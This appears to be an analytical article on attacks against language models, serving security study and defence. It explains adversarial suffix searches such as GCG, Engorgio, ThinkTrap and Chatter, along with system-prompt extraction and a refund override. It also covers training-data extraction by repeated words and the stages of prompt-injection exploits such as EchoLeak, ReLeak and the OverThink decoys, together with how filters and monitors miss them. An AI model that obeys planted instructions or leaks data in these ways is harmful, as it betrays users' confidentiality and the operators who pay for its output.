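| **Allowed content** | A customer asks the shoe shop's assistant whether a boot comes in size 9 | A customer gets the assistant to write 1,250 riddles |
| **Forbidden content** | A user gets a model to swear once by asking it to play a pirate | The pirate swears his way through a poem of 1,000 stanzas |

A content filter could catch both pirates but would miss the riddles. A token budget could catch the riddles and the long poem but would miss the single oath. The long poem is a jailbreak, and it is also length abuse if somebody else pays for it. Fixing one problem doesn't fix the other, because a clean version of the poem would cost just as much and one rude stanza would still break the rule.

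The boundary between the columns depends on the application, and the one between the rows depends on the provider's rules. OpenAI, for example, permits profanity when a user explicitly asks for it in a creative context, and its example is rap lyrics about cats with a swear word in every line. Under that rule, both pirate examples move to the first row, but the long poem is still expensive.

### Would a rule against waste make length abuse a jailbreak?

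If a provider's rules define what is forbidden, the provider could presumably make length abuse a jailbreak by forbidding wasteful answers. Whether that works depends on whether the rule governs how the model behaves or how people may use the service.

The Model Spec is of the first kind. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls it its formal framework for model behaviour. The company presented the first draft in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), and it included the default "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits". Under the October 2025 version, models should write succinctly, but give longer answers on complicated topics, such as quantum mechanics or the small claims court, and shorter ones to simple factual questions. The main changes for August 2026 in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* concern teenagers, false premises and clarity about what a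 model can do, rather than the length of answers.

This style guidance helps a model choose a suitable length when the user hasn't specified one. A model fails to follow it if it answers a question about the capital of France with a history of the country, which is close to an example in the Model Spec. But the Model Spec also tells the model to follow the user's explicit instructions, and a request for 1,000 stanzas is an explicit instruction. The style guidance alone therefore doesn't make that request a jailbreak.

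OpenAI can take action against the accounts of people who violate its usage policies. If such a policy banned deliberate waste, a provider would have a reason to suspend a saboteur for breaking the terms of service, even though the saboteur hadn't made the model break any of its own rules.

A request for a very long answer can become a jailbreak if the model has a rule against such answers. Suppose a provider trains its model to decline any request for more than 500 items, and a user gets 1,250 riddles anyway by wrapping the request in a story. That request is a jailbreak because it got around the rule, even though the riddles are harmless. Feiglin and colleagues describe their prompts as free of "policy circumvention", but that would not be true of some of the same prompts at this provider.

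The cost would be the same at a provider with no such rule, so an incident log that recorded only "jailbreak" would omit the main damage. An operator needs to record both the tokens and the jailbreak, because the tokens alone would not show that the safeguard failed.

Such a rule would also stop a teacher who wants riddles for the whole school year. Claude Sonnet's refusals of long quotations illustrate the likely mistakes. They may have saved many tokens, but a history student who wanted the full text of *Common Sense* probably couldn't have got it from the model.

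## Adversarial suffixes and endless repetition: one technique, several harms

The best-known automated search for adversarial suffixes, from July 2023, was used to make models give forbidden answers. In 2024, another group used the same search to make a model reveal its instructions, promise a refund, end its reply immediately or write thousands of tokens of gibberish.

### Searching for the first words of an answer

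Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, searched for a suffix that makes a model likely to open its reply by agreeing and repeating the request, with words such as "Sure, here is" followed by whatever the user asked for. They chose this opening because people who wrote jailbreaks by hand had noticed that a model which starts by agreeing tends to go on to comply. A target of "Sure" alone would have been too loose, because a suffix instructing the model to forget the question and tell a joke could also produce it.

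At each stage, a number called the loss measures how far the search still has to go:

loss = −log P(target opening, given the prompt and suffix)

The model calculates the probability of each token in the opening from the text before it, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole opening. Suppose the opening has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Their product is 0.36 and the loss is about 1.02. If a change to the suffix raises the first probability to 0.9, the product rises to about 0.65 and the loss falls to about 0.43.

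Testing every possible change would take too long. With a suffix of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 640,000 ways to replace a single token. The search narrows them down with the gradient, a calculation on the model's internal numbers that estimates how each replacement would affect the loss. One round works like this:

1. The gradient gives a shortlist of promising replacements for every position in the suffix.
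2. The program picks a random batch of replacements from the shortlists.
3. It runs the model on each candidate and measures the true loss.
4. It keeps the candidate with the lowest loss and starts the next round from there.

Calculating a model's gradient requires a copy of the model, so Zou and colleagues searched for a single suffix that worked on many requests and several open models at once, then tried it on commercial models. On the open model Vicuna, their method elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviours. The transferred attacks succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 2.1% of the time on Claude, though those models are long out of date. The researchers suspected that the GPT models were easier targets because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

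None of these figures measures the cost of generating the answers. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) counts an attack as successful, as Zou and colleagues do, if the answer contains none of 29 stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". An answer without these phrases passes whether it is one line or ten pages long, even if it is nonsense.

### The same search with other targets

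In *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) used the same search with different targets. They worked mainly on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, an open model that Meta had tuned heavily for safety. For most targets, they measured success by how much of the intended text appeared in the answer, averaged over 50 attempts.

| What the search aimed for | Result | Harm |
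|---|---|---|
| A fixed obscenity | 100% success for several strings | The model breaks a rule (jailbreak) |
| A word-for-word copy of the system prompt | 90.4% success with one string | Disclosure of confidential text |
| A promised refund from a car dealer's chatbot with orders never to give one | 100% success | A customer overrides the operator (direct prompt injection) |
| A two-word greeting, 24 times in a row | Average answer rises from 128 to 6,019 tokens | Cost, and possibly denial of service |
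| The end-of-sequence token, straight away | The conversation ends at once | The user gets no answer |

The long answers were 47 times the usual length. Without the attack, the longest of 50 answers had 178 tokens. With it, the model started on the greeting, then lapsed into gibberish and kept generating text. When the software always picked the most likely token instead of choosing partly at random, answers averaged 14,613 tokens. Geiping and colleagues remark that a stricter limit on response length would have been a better implementation.

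One string can also cause more than one harm. In another experiment, the string made the model copy out its system prompt and write a command to email the prompt to the attacker. The model did both 54.7% of the time, though the email function was hypothetical.

A string's appearance gives only a rough idea of its target. Geiping and colleagues found fragments of programming code, sudden changes of language and unclosed brackets in strings with very different aims. Some of the refund strings contained recognisable pieces of "yes" and "bank details". But one string for copying the system prompt contained no letters of the alphabet and still succeeded 80% of the time, slightly more often than the versions that contained words. The researchers also found longer strings harder to interpret.

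Wolf and others proved, under certain assumptions, that a long enough prompt can bring about any behaviour that a model has some chance of showing. If those assumptions hold, the same technique could make a model generate endless output or stop immediately.

### Searching for cost

Before ChatGPT, Shumailov and colleagues (2020), in *Sponge Examples*, searched for inputs that make a neural network use as much energy or time as possible. On language tasks, one approach was to use text that splits into unusually many tokens. In their example, a 16-letter word takes four tokens when spelled correctly and seven with one wrong letter, while a malicious string of the same length takes 16. They report up to 30 times the energy use and 27 times the running time on language tasks, and their attack on Microsoft's Azure translator raised its response time from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. The search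 also works without access to the model's internals, because an attacker can time responses from outside.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble On*, found that sponge examples were unreliable on newer language models and sometimes led to shorter answers than normal prompts. Their own method, Engorgio, goes after the end-of-sequence token. The main part of its loss adds up the probability of that token at every position in the text:

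loss = P₁(end) + P₂(end) + … + P_S(end)

Here *S* is the maximum length. A second term favours text to which the model assigns high probability, so that the prompt leads smoothly into a long continuation.

If a model had the same probability *h* of stopping at every step, its average answer would be 1/*h* tokens long, so lowering that probability from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2,000 would raise the average from 200 tokens to 2,000. In a real model the probability changes from step to step, but lowering it throughout still makes answers longer, up to the output cap.

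Engorgio needs full access to a model. Dong and colleagues tested it on 13 open models with between 125 million and 30 billion parameters, usually with 32-token prompts. The outputs were 2 to 13 times the normal length, but these ratios depend on the token limit. With a limit of 1,024 tokens for prompt and answer together, the average output of a model called Samantha rose from 232 tokens to 944, about four times as many. With a limit of 4,096, it rose from 314 to 3,952, almost 13 times as many.

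The attack worked less well when the model sampled more randomly. At a temperature of 0.1, where the model nearly always picks the likeliest token, 98% of StableLM's answers hit the limit. At 0.7, only 33% did. Dong and colleagues noticed that the odd-looking prompts sometimes confused a model into giving a brief reply. They raised the share to 83% by adding an ordinary sentence before the string to encourage a long answer.

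Li and colleagues designed ThinkTrap for an attacker who sees only the text that a service returns, so it works without gradients. It scores prompts only by the length of the answer. Each 20-token prompt is represented by just 20 numbers, which a fixed formula turns into text. The program sends a group of these prompts to the service, counts the tokens in each reply, and draws its next group from near the ones that drew the longest replies.

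They tried this on eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, with a cap of 4,096 tokens per answer. For four of the models, a search using 10,000 tokens in total found a prompt that reached the cap. That is fewer than three full-length answers, so these models must have been easy to set off. The others took up to 100,000 tokens. Li and colleagues put the cost of a search at between 2 cents for DeepSeek R1 and 44 cents for the most expensive case. Even at GPT-6.2 Astra's price of $40 per million output tokens, 100,000 tokens would cost $4.

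The prompts rarely worked on other models. Those that Li and colleagues developed for DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter model, which is built on Llama, produced fewer than 800 tokens on other Llama models. They worked much better on models trained on the same DeepSeek examples, even when the underlying model was different. This fits Zou and colleagues' suspicion about Vicuna and ChatGPT, and it suggests that the weakness comes more from late training than from the basic design. Li and colleagues couldn't make many early models, such as Llama 2, write at great length. They think those models were unable to produce long answers, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' earlier finding that fine-tuning on short examples limits length.

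### An opening phrase that starts an argument

The most recent of these attacks, described in *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026), again steers the first words of an answer, but replaces the agreeable opening used in 2023 with one that expresses doubt or a wish to reconsider. A reasoning model that begins this way tends to question itself, try another approach and question that too. The researchers argue that a short target is easier to elicit than a long one, such as a greeting repeated 24 times, where one stray token can send the model off course.

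Their loss has three parts:

loss = α × L(doubt) + β × L(attention) + λ × L(uncertainty)

The first part uses the same kind of formula as Zou and colleagues, with the doubtful opening phrase as its target. The second rewards strings that keep the model's attention on that phrase after words such as "wait" and "but". Attention here means the weights that determine how strongly a model draws on each earlier token. The third rewards uncertainty about the next token, because a model normally becomes more certain as it nears an answer. The factors α, β and λ set the balance between the parts. Without the second and third parts, the average answer in one test fell from 13,346 to 8,088 tokens, so the opening phrase alone accounts for much of the effect.

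With full access to the model, Miao and colleagues ran the 2023 search for 3,000 rounds to find a 20-token string. They placed it before the question, so it is a prefix rather than a suffix, but the technique is the same. They also developed a version that works without access to the model's internals. It estimates statistically how well untested strings will work and tries the most promising ones. This version still appears to require the probabilities of individual tokens, since its loss includes them, whereas ThinkTrap requires only the length of the reply, which every service reveals.

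The headline result is an answer 31.5 times as long as normal, or 18.5 times without access to the model's internals. Both figures come from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model working on school maths problems, with a cap of 16,384 tokens. The same experiment on two other models gave much smaller ratios. For comparison, the table also includes a plain-language prompt that asks for exhaustive reasoning.

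| Model | Normal answer, in tokens | Plain wordy prompt | Chatter, without internal access | Chatter, with full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 424 | 2.1× | 18.5× | 31.5× |
| gpt-oss-20b | 253 | 4.2× | 4.7× | 7.8× |
| QwQ-32B | 991 | 2.7× | 3.2× | 3.3× |

On QwQ-32B, thousands of rounds of searching had little more effect than a page of ordinary instructions. Strings that Miao and colleagues had optimised on small models roughly doubled the length of answers from OpenAI's o3 on the school problems, but added only about a quarter to those from DeepSeek R1. A new search against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a far larger model, raised the average answer length on those problems from 240 tokens to 2,860. On three harder sets of tasks, where normal answers were already long, the average roughly tripled.

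The attack also reduced the small DeepSeek model's accuracy on a set of harder maths problems from 92.5% to 16.4%, mainly because the model often reached the cap before giving a result. An operator who monitors answer quality might notice this.

### What happened to the servers

An answer 30 times as long doesn't make a service 30 times as slow for everyone else. Three of the groups ran their attacks against a model on a server, and the results depended heavily on the equipment.

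Dong and colleagues rented server capacity from Hugging Face and had users send requests to StableLM at the same time. One user in ten was an attacker on the smallest set-up, and five in a hundred were on the largest. The model took about as long to process each honest request as it did without attackers, but those requests waited much longer in the queue, and the server completed far fewer of them per minute.

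Li and colleagues sent an 8-billion-parameter model ten attack prompts a minute and allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens. After about 80 prompts, the graphics processors ran out of memory, and many requests failed or timed out. However, the server had very little capacity to begin with. It ran on four consumer graphics cards that first went on sale in 2018, and it slowed down markedly even with a cap of 256 tokens per answer, which at ten answers a minute is only 43 tokens a second. A cap of 128 tokens kept it stable but would make most chat services useless.

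In a second experiment, Li and colleagues ran a 70-billion-parameter model on eight professional processors and tried to protect it by stopping any answer that kept repeating the same four-token sequences. The service still collapsed after a few dozen attack prompts, because the long answers repeated themselves in different words. Letting each request generate a fixed number of tokens before giving way to the next one worked better against a single attacker, but it slowed down honest users who needed long answers, and several attackers at once could still clog the queue.

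Miao and colleagues used vLLM, software that many companies use to serve models, on one professional graphics processor. When attack prompts made up a tenth of the traffic in their test of defences, the average number of requests in progress rose from 2.2 to 17.4, and generation slowed from 79 to 60 tokens a second. The wait for the first token rose from 22 to 40 milliseconds, an increase no human user would notice. Memory use stayed below a fifth of what was available. The server became severely congested only when attack prompts made up a much larger share of the traffic.

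These results fit Wang and colleagues' earlier tests of plain requests, where a few long answers barely delayed other users but a coordinated stream of them filled the server's memory. An answer of a given length puts the same load on the server whether an automated search or a person produced the prompt.

### What the search adds to a plain request

Wang and colleagues also found that plain requests could produce outputs as long as optimised ones did, with a small fraction of the preparation. Dong and colleagues' results appear to contradict this. On the model Vicuna, their prompts produced 789 tokens on average, while prompts that began by asking for longer output produced 252, fewer than ordinary prompts did. But a general request for more text is weaker than a request for 1,250 riddles, which gives the model a task it can't finish in a few sentences.

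The comparison in *Chatter Attack* has a similar limit, because the researchers attached every string and every wordy instruction to a question with a short answer, such as a maths problem. A plain-language instruction can make a model explain a sum at length, but a sum needs only limited explanation. The search is most useful here because it can lengthen an answer that has no reason to be long. An attacker might need it against a tutoring service that accepts only maths questions and would reject a request for riddles. Miao and colleagues mention that the string could also sit in a document that somebody else gives to the model.

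A search mostly requires access and effort from the attacker. Dong and colleagues needed about 165 seconds on one high-end graphics processor to make a prompt for a 7-billion-parameter model. The attacker can reuse that prompt at least until the provider changes the model or blocks the string. The transfer tests suggest that a new model often requires a new search. By contrast, anyone can rewrite a request for riddles in a minute if a filter starts to block it.

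### Why a filter catches gibberish and misses riddles

The usual way to detect odd-looking text is to measure its perplexity, which expresses how badly a language model predicts it:

perplexity = exp(−average of log *p*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives each token in turn. If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Ordinary sentences have low perplexity because each word makes the next one easier to guess. A string from a gradient search tends to have high perplexity because the search picks tokens for their effect on the loss, whether or not they form a sentence. A request for 1,250 riddles is an ordinary sentence, so a perplexity filter would not flag it.

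The filter doesn't catch every searched string either. In Miao and colleagues' simulated service, the filter reduced the average number of requests in progress from 17.4 to 11.0, still five times the normal level. Dong and colleagues added an ordinary sentence to a string to cope with randomness, which also makes the whole prompt look more natural.

A stricter filter blocks more honest users. Dong and colleagues collected 400 legitimate instructions, machine-translated them into nine other languages, and checked how many of the resulting 4,000 looked more unusual than their attack prompts. Between 4.3% and 18.6% did, depending on the model. Even at the lowest rate, a filter strict enough to block the attacks would turn away about 4,300 of every 100,000 honest requests. The figure may be too high for an English-only service, since nine tenths of the test set were machine translations. But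 people also paste error logs, chemical names and half-finished code into chatbots, all of which look unusual by the same measure.

Miao and colleagues tested two ways of monitoring the output. The first flagged word-for-word repetition, but fewer than 5% of the attacks triggered it. The second used another model to judge whether the reasoning was excessive, and it missed up to 65.6% of the attacks because they resembled legitimate reasoning about a hard problem. Both checks ran after the model had finished, when it had already generated an average of 10,000 to 15,000 tokens.

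### Asking for one word for ever

A request to repeat a single word forever can make a model reveal training data as well as produce very long output. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported this in November 2023 in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, repeated the word many times before switching to unrelated text, some of which matched documents from its training data word for word.

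To confirm this, the researchers compared the output with a huge collection of text from the web and counted only matches of at least 50 tokens. They recovered more than 10,000 different passages with about $200 worth of requests. Some included real people's contact details.

The attackers paid for their own tokens, so OpenAI lost no money on them. The harm was to confidentiality, and where the passages contained private information, the attack was data exfiltration. The request contained no gibberish, and the attackers didn't use a search to find it. It didn't ask for private data, so a filter for suspicious topics would have missed it.

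The researchers told OpenAI about the problem before they published. In December 2023, the news site 404 Media reported that when users asked ChatGPT to repeat a word for ever, it warned them that they might be violating OpenAI's content policy or terms of service. Such a warning stops people from using that wording, but it doesn't remove memorised text from the model, so a different wording might still extract it.

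*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) explains why repetition derails a model. Language models direct a surprisingly large share of their attention to the first token of a text, whatever it is. Researchers call this token an attention sink, and models depend on it to write fluently. An early layer identifies the first token partly by the absence of other tokens before it.

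This method fails on a long run of identical tokens. The layer combines information from earlier tokens by taking a weighted average, and the average of many identical values is the same as one of them. The model therefore processes the hundredth "banana" much like a first token. Later layers then treat a whole series of tokens as attention sinks, and the model stops carrying out its task. Yona and colleagues also found non-repeating sequences that cause the same fault, and they developed a small change to the model that fixes it without harming general performance. Their account explains why the model stops repeating the word, but not why so much of the text that follows is memorized.

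### What an operator can infer from the text

Optimised strings and repeated words give an operator different kinds of evidence. A person is unlikely to type a long optimised string by accident, so finding one is good evidence that somebody made it on purpose. The riddles provide no such evidence. Even with an optimised string, the operator can't tell whether its maker wanted an obscenity, a system prompt or a large bill, or which of these harms a filter prevented by blocking it.

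An adversarial string in a message doesn't prove that the sender created it. Geiping and colleagues built a string using only Chinese characters that makes a model return a web address of the attacker's choice when a user asks for a translation. The string is nonsense to anyone who reads Chinese, but someone who doesn't could easily copy it from a web page and ask a chatbot to translate it. An operator who suspended that user's account would punish the attack's intended victim.

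When a request asks a model to repeat a word endlessly, the output is a better guide to the harm than the request's text or origin. A child who wants to see a chatbot say "banana" forever may send the same request as a researcher who is after training data. If the output is 5,000 repetitions of the word and nothing else, the operator has lost some money. If the model starts producing somebody's email signature after the first few hundred repetitions, the operator has a privacy problem, even if the answer was short enough to cost almost nothing.

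## Poisoned documents: stealing data compared with running up cost

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term indirect prompt injection for instructions planted in material that a model reads. They tried it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, by hiding instructions on a web page where human visitors wouldn't see them. In one test, the hidden instructions were to find out the user's name. The researchers, posing as a user, mentioned working as a journalist. The assistant asked whether they wrote under their real name, and later offered a link with the name encoded in its address. Following the link would have sent the name to the attacker.

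The paper lists six kinds of threat: information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and loss of availability. Loss of availability includes making a model useless to its user, blocking one of its functions and slowing it down. Earlier attackers had typically needed optimised sponge examples to slow a model, but Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could plant text instructing a language model to do something time-consuming in the background. They added that the target might be the service rather than its user.

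Data theft and wasted computing time have therefore been on the same list since 2023, as two possible results of one entry route. The passage on availability discusses delay and disruption but not financial cost, which matters more now that a model can generate thousands of hidden tokens to answer a single question.

### EchoLeak: from an incoming email to a leak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails, files and chats. Only employees can use it, but anyone can send them an email. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that one such email could extract private data, an attack they named EchoLeak. Its number in the public catalogue of software flaws is CVE-2025-32711. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives the discoverers' account. The attack had to get past a boundary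 at every stage:

1. **Into the mailbox.** Microsoft used a classifier to keep injected prompts away from the model. It missed this email, which read like instructions to an employee and never mentioned AI.
2. **Into the model's input.** When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email and put it alongside internal documents. The email was long and touched on many office topics, which made retrieval more likely.
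3. **From the email to the private data.** The model followed the outsider's instructions, picked out the most sensitive information it could see and put it into a web address in its answer.
4. **Into the displayed answer.** Copilot removed links to outside websites, but its filter didn't recognise a less common way of writing them.
5. **Out of the organisation.** The address was supposedly that of an image, so the employee's browser tried to load it automatically. The browser accepted images only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch outside addresses on request, and it passed the data on.

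The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, but did have to ask Copilot something that made it retrieve the email. The email also told Copilot not to cite it, so the employee might have noticed only a broken image.

Ravia calls the third stage an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text directs a model to trusted data without the user's consent. The other failures made the attack possible in this product, but a scope violation could occur in any assistant that reads outsiders' messages and private files together.

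Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the researchers published it on 11 June, and customers had nothing to install. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that the changes to Copilot included stripping the relevant kinds of link and embedded image from incoming external content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using external messages in some situations. Blocking those messages restores a boundary, but it makes Copilot less useful to someone whose job is answering customers.

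*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists two severity scores for EchoLeak, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. It did affect a real product, but the known leaks took place in researchers' tests.

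### The same kind of leak in 2026

Similar flaws have continued to appear in Copilot. In June 2026, *Hackers turn Microsoft 365 Copilot into a one-click data theft tool* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that the security company Varonis had combined three bugs into SearchLeak, an attack that required one click from the victim. The Next Web observed that prompt injection was making old, well-understood web vulnerabilities dangerous again, a description that also fits the last two stages of EchoLeak.

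On 3 December 2026, the team behind EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs, published the closest counterpart: three more attacks that required no click. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel, one year later. They also begin with an email that Copilot retrieves during an ordinary request. The data could leave through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot ran (AIAIAI.FYI, *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2026). The isolated environment where Copilot ran code was supposed to block outgoing traffic but failed to do so.

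Microsoft closed the three routes between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knows of no real attacks. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Still, finding three new routes in one year suggests that closing them one at a time leaves the underlying weakness in place.

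### OverThink: a correct answer at many times the cost

*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates an attack that uses planted text to run up an application's costs. The researchers first released the work in February 2025 and have since extended it to newer models. The attack targets applications that use a reasoning model to answer questions about outside material. The attacker adds an unrelated problem, called a decoy, to a page or file that the application is likely to read. The model works on the decoy in its hidden reasoning and then answers the user's question as usual.

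In one example, a user asked what year the first human landed on Mars. The model used 384 tokens with a clean encyclopaedia article and 10,624 when the article contained a decoy. Even with the decoy, it correctly replied that nobody has landed there.

A problem's difficulty for humans was a poor guide to how many reasoning tokens models used. Averaged over three models, a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923 reasoning tokens, while a simple Sudoku took 21,080. Kumar and colleagues suspect that models spend longest on tasks with many small steps that they can check, because they try again after each failed check. For the main experiments, the researchers had a language model generate variations of a type of step-by-step decision problem and kept those that led to the most reasoning.

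They tested a general version of the attack, which can go into any document, on nine models. The largest increase was 46 times, for OpenAI's o1 on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. That ratio owes a lot to how little reasoning the questions normally need:

| Task given to o1 | Normal reasoning tokens | With the decoy | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, short passages | 160 | 7,440 | 46× |
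| FreshQA, general knowledge | 570 | 7,150 | 13× |
| Murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6× |

The decoy added between about 6,400 and 7,300 tokens in each case. This count is more useful to an operator because it determines the extra cost per answer. At GPT-6.2 Astra's output price, 7,280 extra tokens cost 29 cents.

A second version fits the decoy to the subject of the document, so that solving it appears necessary for understanding the text. This takes more work for each document. Kumar and colleagues compared both versions on 50 FreshQA questions, with and without the automated optimisation:

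| Planted text | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| General | 6.4× | 5.8× |
| General, optimised | 21.2× | 11.4× |
| Fitted to the document | 24.2× | 12.5× |
| Fitted and optimised | 27.7× | 23.3× |

The fitted version was stronger here, although the paper says elsewhere that the general one increases reasoning more. The 46-fold result doesn't establish which is stronger, since it comes from another model and easier questions.

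The answers mostly stayed as good as before, but not always. GPT-5's accuracy was 86% without an attack and between 80% and 88% with one, on a test where each question was worth two percentage points. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 90% to as low as 78%. With the strongest version of the attack, some of R1's answers also contained material from the decoy, which a careful user might notice.

An attacker may not need access to the target model. A decoy developed on o1 increased DeepSeek R1's reasoning 12-fold, slightly more than one developed on R1 itself. Transfer was much weaker in some other pairings, such as from o1-mini to o1, where reasoning increased 2.9-fold. Newer models weren't safer, as the general attack increased reasoning on FreshQA 4-fold for o3-mini and 6-fold for GPT-5.

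The researchers also planted decoys in software projects and ran three coding agents on them. The decoys were most effective in skill files, which are reusable instructions for a particular kind of job. Decoys there increased reasoning 4.3 times in OpenAI's Codex, 2.8 times in Anthropic's Claude Code and 12.7 times in OpenCode. All the finished programs passed their tests.

For Codex, however, most of the extra tokens were visible. Its reasoning rose by about 600 tokens, while its other output rose by more than 7,000 because the agents wrote additional files to solve the decoys. A developer could have found these files by looking through the working folder.

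### Defences tested against OverThink

Three commercial or open guardrails, Lakera, GA Guard and Llama Guard, flagged none of the planted text. They check for jailbreaks or prompt injections, and a maths problem contains few of the usual signs of either.

Kumar and colleagues then had GPT-4o remove irrelevant material from the documents before the reasoning model read them. Against the fitted version, this reduced reasoning to slightly below its normal level, but accuracy was only 30%, compared with 60% without an attack. The filter probably removed useful facts that the attacker had tied to the decoy. Against the general version, reasoning remained at about six times its normal level, and none of the answers were correct.

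Paraphrasing the documents worked better than the paper's description of the defences as "largely ineffective" suggests. The general attack no longer increased reasoning, and the fitted one increased it by only half. Accuracy was 50% with the general attack and 40% with the fitted one. These percentages are uncertain, since the same table gives 60% accuracy without an attack and 100% with an attack but no defence, which suggests that the test used very few questions.

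Paraphrasing also costs money. In the FreshQA experiment, the model received about 7,300 input tokens per question, most of them presumably from the retrieved article. Rewriting all of that text at full length would generate roughly as many tokens as the attack added, and the operator would have to do it for every document, poisoned or not. A cheaper model or a short summary would reduce the cost but could lose details that the user needs.

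### Two attacks through the same door

| | EchoLeak | OverThink |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the planted text | An outsider who could email an employee | Anyone able to change a page or file that the application reads |
| Whose authority the attacker usurped | The employee's, whose access rights Copilot used | The user's and operator's, who decide what work the model should do |
| What left the system | Private data | Nothing, apart from the usual answer |
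| Who bore the loss | The organisation that owned the data | Whoever paid for the tokens |
| What the user saw | An answer, perhaps with a broken image | An answer, perhaps after a long wait |
| What a log could show | A web request with data in the address | A high reasoning count beside a short answer |

An attacker gains nothing directly from an OverThink attack, whoever pays for the extra tokens. Stolen data can be sold or used for blackmail, but those tokens benefit only someone who wants the victim to lose money, such as a competitor.

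Stealing data can also do serious damage with fewer successful attacks. One leaked document may be enough to ruin a negotiation, and the company can't get the secret back. At 29 cents an answer, an operator would have to serve about 34,000 poisoned answers to lose $10,000. An attacker trying to run up cost therefore needs a page that many people ask about, or an agent that reads the same file repeatedly.

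The log that records a data theft may belong to the model provider rather than the victim. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, a 2025 attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, in which an email contained hidden instructions for the model to search the inbox and send what it found to the attacker's website. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and company computers might have no record of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw by early August 2025.

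In an OverThink attack, the operator can usually see how many reasoning tokens each response used, but not what the model was reasoning about. A single high count is weak evidence of an attack, because the user may have asked a hard question. If the operator also records which documents the model read, they may find that easy questions use many reasoning tokens only when the model reads one particular page, which would be a good reason to inspect that page.

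### Which defences carry over

EchoLeak works only if Copilot's answer can cause contact with an outside server. Otherwise the attacker never receives the secret, even if the model has followed every instruction in the email. *Trust No AI* (2024) reports that Amazon closed a similar leak in its business assistant by no longer displaying links in clickable form. ReLeak shows how hard it is to block every route to an outside server, but blocking them all would still prevent the theft. Blocking these routes doesn't help against OverThink, because the damage is complete once the model has done the extra reasoning, and the attacker doesn't need to receive anything.

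A spending limit, by contrast, bounds what a decoy can cost but may not stop data theft, because an answer that leaks a password needn't be any longer than one that doesn't. The limit also has to apply to the right tokens. Gu and colleagues distinguish caps on the work that enters an expensive stage from caps on the results that leave it. A limit on the length of the visible answer caps results, so it would miss OverThink: o1's visible answers to the FreshQA questions averaged about 70 tokens with or without the attack.

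A cap that includes reasoning limits the bill, but if the model uses its whole allowance on the decoy, the user gets an incomplete answer or none. Kumar and colleagues suggest setting the reasoning allowance based only on the user's question, which the attacker didn't write. A question about the first landing on Mars would then get a small allowance however complicated the article looked. The user might still lose the answer, but the operator could retry without the suspicious document.

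Separating instructions from data addresses the cause that both attacks share. Reddy and Gujral recommend marking external text as such and telling the model not to obey commands inside it. Ordinary business email is full of commands, such as a request to send a report by Friday, so malicious ones are hard for a filter to recognise. Marking text by origin avoids that problem, because Copilot may summarise the request for a report but should not carry it out. Under the same rule, a model should ignore text on a web page that instructs it to solve a puzzle first.

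The marks help only if the model follows them, and it processes them as tokens like any others. Software outside the model can enforce a stricter boundary against EchoLeak by keeping external emails and confidential files out of the same request. That wouldn't stop OverThink, which needs no confidential files.

Separation is also harder for coding agents, which often have to follow instructions in files that didn't come from the user. A skill file, for example, is only useful if the agent follows it. A developer who installs one lets its author decide some of how the agent does a job, but surely doesn't authorize the author to make the agent solve unrelated problems at the developer's expense. The model would have to judge whether each instruction serves the task, which is difficult when a decoy is written to fit its surroundings.

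### Is a planted puzzle an instruction?

Kumar and colleagues call OverThink an indirect prompt injection, and most of their experiments support the label. The general version explicitly tells the model to solve a problem before answering, and some versions also ask for a trivial change to the finished work. The model follows these instructions even though the person who wrote them has no authority to give them. The attack is therefore still a prompt injection, even though the user gets a correct answer.

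The case against the label is strongest for the image experiments. The researchers altered pictures of familiar subjects by adding irrelevant details, such as an abstract art style or facts about cats in Swahili, and asked ordinary questions about them. Reasoning rose 2.7 times for Kimi K2.6, 2.2 times for GPT-5 and 1.5 times for Claude Sonnet 5. An unusual style isn't an instruction, and the model reasons more because there is more to interpret, as a person might.

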